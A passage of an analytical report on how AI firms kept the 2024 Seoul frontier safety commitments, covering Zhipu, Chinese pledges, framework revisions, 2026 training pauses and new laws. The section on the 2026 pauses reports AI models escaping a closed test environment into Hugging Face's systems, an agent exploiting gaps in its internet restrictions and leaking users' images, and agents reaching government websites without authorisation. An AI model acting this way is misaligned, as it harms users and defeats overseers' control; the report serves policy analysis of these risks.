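The evidence on Zhipu is better because the company has answered questions about its framework, though not consistently. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) released that July, Zhipu said it had published a framework and was putting it into practice. The institute repeated this in its November 2025 record of which companies had kept the Seoul promise. In the 2026 survey, Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote that answer, so the word "yet" doesn't commit Zhipu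 to publishing a framework later.

The 2025 answer was probably wrong, because METR found nothing before or after it. Zhipu may have been counting an internal document or a Chinese industry pledge it signed in December 2024.

Zhipu has since listed its shares in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, according to the Beijing municipal government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026). Its first annual environmental, social and governance report, Zhipu AI (2026), has sections on technology ethics, information security and risk control. The board approved that report on 27 March 2026, before the Future of Life Institute sent out its survey on 20 April. Zhipu therefore did not regard the report as a safety framework.

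### What Zhipu does about safety

In 2026 Zhipu told the institute that it has a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), filtering harmful content, and controls for its online services. A year earlier it had called such information confidential. It also repeated its 2025 claims that it can return to an older version of a model worldwide within twelve hours, that it has a written emergency plan with a named commander, and that it has government contacts for each type of risk. It reported a full live emergency drill for the first time in 2026.

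In its 2025 answers, Zhipu said that before releasing its latest model, it had trained versions of it to excel at dangerous tasks, including biological, chemical and cyber ones, to see how harmful the model could become. OpenAI and xAI said they had done no such testing on theirs. Zhipu also said that a written policy requires it to tell a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. If that is true, Zhipu already has the kind of threshold it promised in Seoul to publish.

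The institute can't verify these answers, and its reviewers gave Zhipu little credit for them. The table compares Zhipu's grades from summer 2026 with those of three other firms.

| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in Seoul | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has published a framework | No | No | Yes | No |
| Risk assessment | F | F | D- | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | F | F |
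| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | D | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D | D- |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | F |

Zhipu's best grade is for current harms, which includes a model's performance on public safety tests. This fits with its safety staff working mainly on its products. The reviewers found much less on the severe risks of future models, which are the focus of the Seoul commitments. They called Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers, but thought its rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation and criticised it for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance.

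Zhipu's leaders do acknowledge those risks in public. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No other company in the institute's index had a leader who signed. But the Future of Life Institute found in December 2025 that such talk, at Zhipu and at the leading American firms, had not yet produced concrete safety plans. Zhipu says it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control. It declined to publish the plan in 2025 because its models were not yet that advanced, and again in 2026 because the field was changing quickly and much remained uncertain.

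### Could Zhipu say that its models are not at the frontier?

The Seoul duties cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a firm that lags behind could argue that they don't apply to it. Zhipu would have trouble making that case in 2026. It released GLM-5.2 on 16 June with open weights, so anyone can download and run the model. CAISI (2026), the US government body that evaluates AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. The Beijing municipal government also placed it among the best open models in the world. The two governments have opposite incentives when they assess Zhipu, so their agreement is some evidence that the model is strong.

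The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index partly by their position on a public ranking of models in April 2026. It explained why it had kept DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time, but gave no such explanation for Zhipu.

On the strictest reading, Zhipu could still argue that no framework was due, because a firm can lead the open models and still trail the closed ones. Some of the strongest models are closed, including Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. But Zhipu doesn't appear to have made this argument. When the institute asked, Zhipu said it had not published a framework, and did not claim that none was due.

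The exemption would also make little sense for a model like GLM-5.2. Once people have downloaded the weights, Zhipu cannot take them back or monitor their use. It can replace a faulty model within twelve hours on its own service, but not on other people's machines.

MiniMax and 01.AI have a better claim to be exempt. Neither is among the nine companies in the index, but their absence is only indirect evidence about their models.

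### The Chinese pledges

All three Chinese signatories also accepted a domestic pledge. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of companies guided by China's industry ministry, launched its own AI Safety Commitments. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists seventeen initial signatories, some under unfamiliar legal names. 01.AI appears as Beijing Zero One Everything, and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu. The others include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and two state telecoms companies.

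The signatories made six commitments. They would:

- appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, and manage risks from development through to use
- test models before releasing or updating them, using specialists who try to make them fail
- protect training data and users' data
- secure the hardware and software on which the models run
- tell the public what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry
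- study the risks of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots

Two phrases in the first commitment come close to the Seoul text, saying that firms should "define realistic safety risk baselines" and outline how they find and reduce risks. But the text contains no deadline, no promise to publish the baselines and no promise to stop. Its priorities also differ from Seoul's. The signatories promised to focus their testing of large models on reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and the text does not mention biological weapons.

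On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the ministry's think tank, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others released a revised version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, which is closer to the Seoul commitments. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese information security website, the new text added sections on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI. Firms would now also assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. The think tank said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing, which is more follow-up than anyone planned for the Seoul commitments.

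The China AI Safety and Development Association hosted that event. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes this network of institutions as pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory has also written a risk management framework for frontier AI with Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. Neither is a Seoul signatory, so their framework doesn't fulfil any firm's promise, but a Chinese developer could use it as a starting point.

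The domestic pledge is unlikely to have replaced the Seoul one for MiniMax and 01.AI, because they accepted the Chinese text two months before their names appeared on the Seoul list. If they had thought the first pledge was enough, they would have had no need to make the second. Replacement is more plausible for Zhipu, which signed in Seoul first. The Chinese pledge came from a body close to Zhipu's own regulator, covered much of the same ground, and arrived just as the Seoul framework was falling due. Zhipu could reasonably have decided that it had done what mattered at home. But in mid-2025 it was still claiming to have published a framework, so it had not openly abandoned the Seoul promise.

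### Why sign and then not publish?

Being outside North America may explain the Chinese firms' lack of a framework for severe risks as much as being Chinese does. Eight of the twenty signatories have published no such framework, the three Chinese firms and five others. If those eight were spread at random among the twenty, all three Chinese firms would be among them only about one time in twenty. But six of the eight signatories outside North America have no framework, and three firms picked at random from that group would all lack one more than a third of the time.

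A lack of capacity is a weak explanation in Zhipu's case. By its own account, the company has a safety team, an emergency plan and a risk threshold, and has tested its models for dangerous abilities. It also had the staff to produce a governance report for investors. Cohere published a framework with no capability thresholds, and xAI published one with blanks. Zhipu could have done at least as much by describing the work it said it was already doing. Limited capacity might explain why a firm publishes a poor framework. It is also a better excuse for MiniMax and 01.AI, since much less is known about their safety work.

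Relations with the United States may have made the promise less valuable to Zhipu. In January 2025, less than four weeks before the Paris deadline, the US government added Zhipu to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, according to evidence the Future of Life Institute collected. If Zhipu had hoped a framework would help its standing in Washington, it now had less reason to finish one. However, Britain and South Korea had hosted the summit, and customers elsewhere could still have valued a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the Seoul list after this, although they may have agreed to sign earlier. Zhipu also kept answering the institute's surveys, in a year when xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not reply, so it evidently still cared what foreign observers thought.

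The best explanation is that breaking the promise had almost no consequences. In Harstad's model, members keep a promise because the others will stop cooperating if they don't. Even a light promise needs some threat behind it, though a weak one is enough. If nobody reacts to a breach, even a very patient member gains nothing by keeping a promise that is at all burdensome. After February 2025 no signatory withdrew or relaxed its own framework in response to Zhipu publishing nothing, and the hosts left Zhipu's name on the list.

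The institute's grades suggest the penalty was small. Zhipu's overall grade fell from a D in the winter of 2025, when the institute believed Zhipu had a framework, to a D- in the summer of 2026, when it knew Zhipu had none. Other changes may have affected the grade too. But Zhipu still finished above xAI, which had given critics more to quote by publishing a framework and was sharply criticized for its contents.

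Unless it was an honest mistake, Zhipu's incorrect answer in 2025 suggests that the company expected some embarrassment from admitting the truth, but not enough to make it produce a document. Stronger pressure worked on xAI, which rewrote its framework around Californian and European rules. Chinese rules don't create the same pressure to publish. According to the institute's summary, the local rules that require risk assessments in advance don't directly apply to Zhipu, and the national standard on managing AI risks is voluntary.

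### What the signature was worth

Even though Zhipu had no framework, its signature allowed outsiders such as the institute to ask whether it had kept a specific promise, and Zhipu eventually had to say no. The same part of the index lists DeepSeek and Alibaba only as "Not Signed". Being able to ask is a real benefit, but it depends on someone continuing to ask and on the firm continuing to answer.

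Signing the commitments did not obviously improve Zhipu's reputation for safety. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud both got a D- for their safety frameworks, though Alibaba Cloud did not sign in Seoul. Mistral, another signatory, got an F.

Those who value contact and precedent can point to the Chinese pledge, which Singer thought Seoul had directly inspired. He said China tends to launch a domestic version of an international initiative shortly before joining the international one, as it did two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. On this view, Seoul influenced companies that never signed its commitments, including Huawei and DeepSeek, and the frontier risks added to the Chinese pledge in 2025 show that this influence is growing.

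The argument is plausible, but it supports the influence of the Seoul text more than that of Zhipu's signature. The text was public, so Chinese officials could have borrowed from it even if no Chinese firm had signed. Zhipu's signature may have made the borrowing easier by showing that a Chinese company could accept such terms without trouble at home, though there is no direct evidence of this. The signature has also been a weak precedent for other Chinese firms. Two more joined the Seoul list in February 2025, and no others had by June 2026.

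The precedent for publishing may even have done harm, because companies that joined later could see that a well-known signatory had let the deadline pass without consequence. Zhipu's conduct also matters to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks both include clauses on less careful competitors. If an open-weight model from Zhipu ever reaches one of their thresholds, they could invoke those clauses, and outsiders would have no published Zhipu threshold to help them judge whether the company had been careful. A Chinese signatory with a real framework could have weakened the excuse for invoking them.

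## What became of the commitments after the deadline

Twelve signatories each published a safety framework. Under the Seoul text, they could change their frameworks to any extent as long as they published their reasons. The signatories have not revised that text, so any added depth had to come from the firms' revisions to their frameworks, newer pledges or law.

Paragraph IV is the clearest test of the revisions. In it, firms promise to stop if they cannot keep a model's risks below the thresholds they set themselves.

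### OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025

OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, two months after the deadline. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. This change is smaller than it sounds because the old scores measured the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. In version 2, OpenAI grades what the model can do and then asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

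OpenAI also stopped tracking how persuasive its models are. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), its recent models had reached medium on that measure, one step below the level that would have blocked a release. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its terms of service, such as by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. By contrast, METR had by December 2025 listed harmful manipulation among the risks covered by version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Both choices are compatible with the Seoul text because the signatories never defined "severe risks".

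The clause most relevant to paragraph IV lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

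These conditions are stricter than the Seoul text, which requires only that a firm explain a change, but they do not satisfy paragraph IV. Suppose a rival's model has no safeguards and already helps novices make a known pathogen. If OpenAI then released an equally capable model with modest safeguards, the release might add little to the overall risk, but the risk from OpenAI's model could still be well above the threshold. Paragraph IV forbids that release, whereas OpenAI's clause might allow it. OpenAI's framework therefore meets paragraph IV only until the company uses the clause.

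AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearer than the old, and much better on the risk that a model misbehaves while OpenAI's staff use it. But it found that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

DeepMind's framework came closer to meeting paragraph IV. The first version let the company add other protocols instead of pausing work, but version 3.0 has loosely worded conditions for halting both development and release. It also has thresholds for misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

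### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the largest change. In October 2024, it described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In an explanation to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

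Anthropic argued more fully in the policy itself that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It reasoned that if a careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company now separates its own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, for example, it plans to keep and analyse logs of all its critical internal development work. Its recommendation for the industry, which is much harder to meet, is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe.

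An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic still makes promises that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such a model, or close to having one, can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
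| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when several developers are close together and even one of them is careless, which is when commercial pressure is strongest. The promises to delay also apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model that could help novices make biological weapons but could not speed up AI progress that much would not trigger them, although Anthropic says it will at least maintain its existing protections against such misuse.

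The promise in the second row of the table is unusual because its depth depends on breadth. Anthropic will accept a costly delay if every relevant competitor is already being careful. The Seoul commitments could have assured Anthropic of this if the signatories had agreed on common thresholds and a way to check them. As written, they gave Anthropic little evidence about how its rivals would behave.

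Version 3.0 meets only part of paragraph IV. Anthropic still has thresholds and a decision-making process. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a risk report. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve it too. But Anthropic can now proceed with a model it considers significantly dangerous if it decides the benefits justify the risk. Paragraph IV allows a firm to continue only if the remaining risk stays below its threshold.

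When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it published its reasons and a list of changes, which is all that the Seoul text requires of a firm that changes its approach. A signatory can therefore withdraw the text's strongest promise without violating the text. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its own commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from AI companies were worthless.

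Anthropic's argument is partly convincing, because a company that expects to abandon a promise under pressure does better to admit it early, and a lone pause might achieve little. However, a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic gave up its promise before reaching that point.

The policy became deeper in other ways. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside reviewers of these reports may publish anything except confidential information. None of the twelve frameworks had promised this when Stelling and colleagues scored them. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April, version 3.2 also allowed the Trust to request a review, according to Anthropic (2026).

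Anthropic also set public goals for its safety work, although it does not treat them as firm commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of these goals, on finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early.

In version 3.1, effective 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in situations that the appendix does not cover. In version 3.4, effective 8 July, it narrowed its threshold for automated research. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while something else, such as a chip shortage, halved it, overall progress would be unchanged and the model would not cross the new threshold, however much of the research it was doing. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration, and admitted that this had proved hard to define.

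Other revisions were also mixed. For example, xAI's June 2026 revision added a condition for stopping but removed the numerical limits. Overall, the frameworks became more informative about risk but less definite about when a firm must stop.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, two of the firms that had loosened their pledges held back some of their most advanced work, starting with OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites that incident and preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources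 to safety.

| When | What the firm held back | Reasons it gave | Did it cite a published threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI: some frontier training | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra was at the Critical level | Yes, for Astra |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work | No |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards | No |
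| November 2026 | Anthropic: general release of new advanced models, and the early training of its next model | Time for staffing and technical changes | No |

The August pause comes closest to what paragraph IV describes. OpenAI had decided in advance that a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, found signs that Astra might be at that level, and slowed down. But OpenAI's rules had restricted the development of its most dangerous models since before Seoul. The breach also came before the pause, and the model responsible for it was not the one whose abilities raised concern about the threshold.

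The September pause followed more incidents. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, an agent in a training task exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites. These were failures to contain a model, and none of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework measures whether containment works.

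According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, to test whether the barriers hold. It also requires more evidence of good behaviour before a model moves to the next stage of development. The post gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that OpenAI held back. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) had given a more specific reason, that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Most published thresholds cover a model's capabilities rather than this kind of behaviour.

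Anthropic's pause is more surprising, because the company had withdrawn its pledge nine months earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November that the company had delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic moved technical staff to safety and security work and began setting up computers that better protect its model weights. It said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had listed its shares only eleven days earlier, so it slowed down while investors were watching closely.

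Both companies had practical reasons to pause. They faced more scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI had found real weaknesses in its systems. Neither cited the Seoul promise as a reason, and both would probably have held back without it, which suggests that the promise had little depth in practice. The pauses also show that a company can be more cautious than its written policy requires, so the weakening of Anthropic's policy is only a partial guide to its conduct.

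A voluntary pause is still less reliable than a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to stop and can choose when to resume. Webtekno found it unclear at the end of November whether OpenAI's September pause was still in effect. Outsiders also can't tell whether a firm would have paused over an equal risk that had drawn no headlines.

### Promises among fewer firms

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer and have access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

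As written, this pledge is deeper than the Seoul text, which in Paragraph VIII requires a firm only to explain how outsiders are involved, if at all. An embedded evaluator could see an unreleased model, the test results and the discussions about them, which developers had rarely shown to outsiders. Only two firms made the pledge, and it does not require either to hold back a dangerous model, although a firm may find it harder to ignore its own threshold when an outsider is watching.

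On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). All six had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks.

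The accord adds little depth for Anthropic, which already commissioned a yearly outside review of its procedures. It adds more for Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, whose 2025 frameworks did not promise an outside audit of compliance. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, and as with the Seoul thresholds, its value will depend on details that the companies mostly control, including what the auditor may examine and publish.

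Both companies called for more on 30 November. Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi noted that Amodei meant these principles as a minimum, but doubted that even Anthropic's highest standards were adequate.

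A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Under their plan, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the two cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic had described the same problem in February, but OpenAI used it to argue for stricter rules for everyone instead of looser ones for itself.

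The Seoul text most obviously lacks shared thresholds, but these need a common measure. OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

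### The duty to publish becomes law

While the firms revised their frameworks, legislators made such frameworks a legal requirement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). GovAI links both acts and the EU's rules to the kind of framework that companies first wrote voluntarily.

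The law is deeper than the Seoul text in some places. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold and does not stop a firm from setting thresholds its models have already passed. California also gives published promises some legal force by requiring firms to comply with them.

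But a company can decide which of its promises the law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal models only in some cases. Anthropic also handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents. A firm that breaks a voluntary promise might therefore still comply with the framework it wrote for the regulator, though no court has yet had to decide how far the duty extends.

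The laws also do little about the eight signatories that never published a framework for severe risks. California's full requirements apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Inflection AI and 01.AI are probably too small. The Technology Innovation Institute is a research body, and IBM and Samsung may never have trained a model that large. California probably could not apply its law to Zhipu or MiniMax, even if they met both tests.

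The EU's rules cover firms that offer sufficiently powerful models in the EU, so they are the rules most likely to apply to Mistral. But the EU code does not require full publication, so Mistral could obey the law without keeping its Seoul promise.

### Did starting wide get in the way?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument for starting small implied that any stricter rules would come from smaller groups, while the common Seoul text stayed the same. That is largely what happened. Two firms promised to accept embedded evaluators, six signed the accord, and governments wrote binding rules for the largest developers, most of which had already published frameworks. None of these steps changed what the other Seoul signatories had promised.

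The evidence that the number of signatories kept the text from being revised is weaker. There is no sign that any firm proposed a stricter Seoul text and met resistance from the others. The hosts also had other reasons to move on, since France had already made safety only one of five topics at the next summit, and a text with five signatories might have gone unrevised too.

Starting with fewer firms would not have solved Anthropic's problem either. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed in 2024 on common thresholds and a firm duty to stop, they would still have faced competition from Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers by 2026, and Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge would have applied to the smaller agreement too. The group would have needed a way to bring its strongest rivals in on the same terms, or to put them at a disadvantage for staying out.

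The wide start may have done harm indirectly. Bringing so many firms under one loose text let the hosts announce an agreement on thresholds before anyone had worked out how to compare them. OpenAI was still looking for a common measure in November 2026, two and a half years later. A smaller group with similar frameworks might have begun that technical work sooner, though the Seoul text did not stop the leading developers from doing so on their own.
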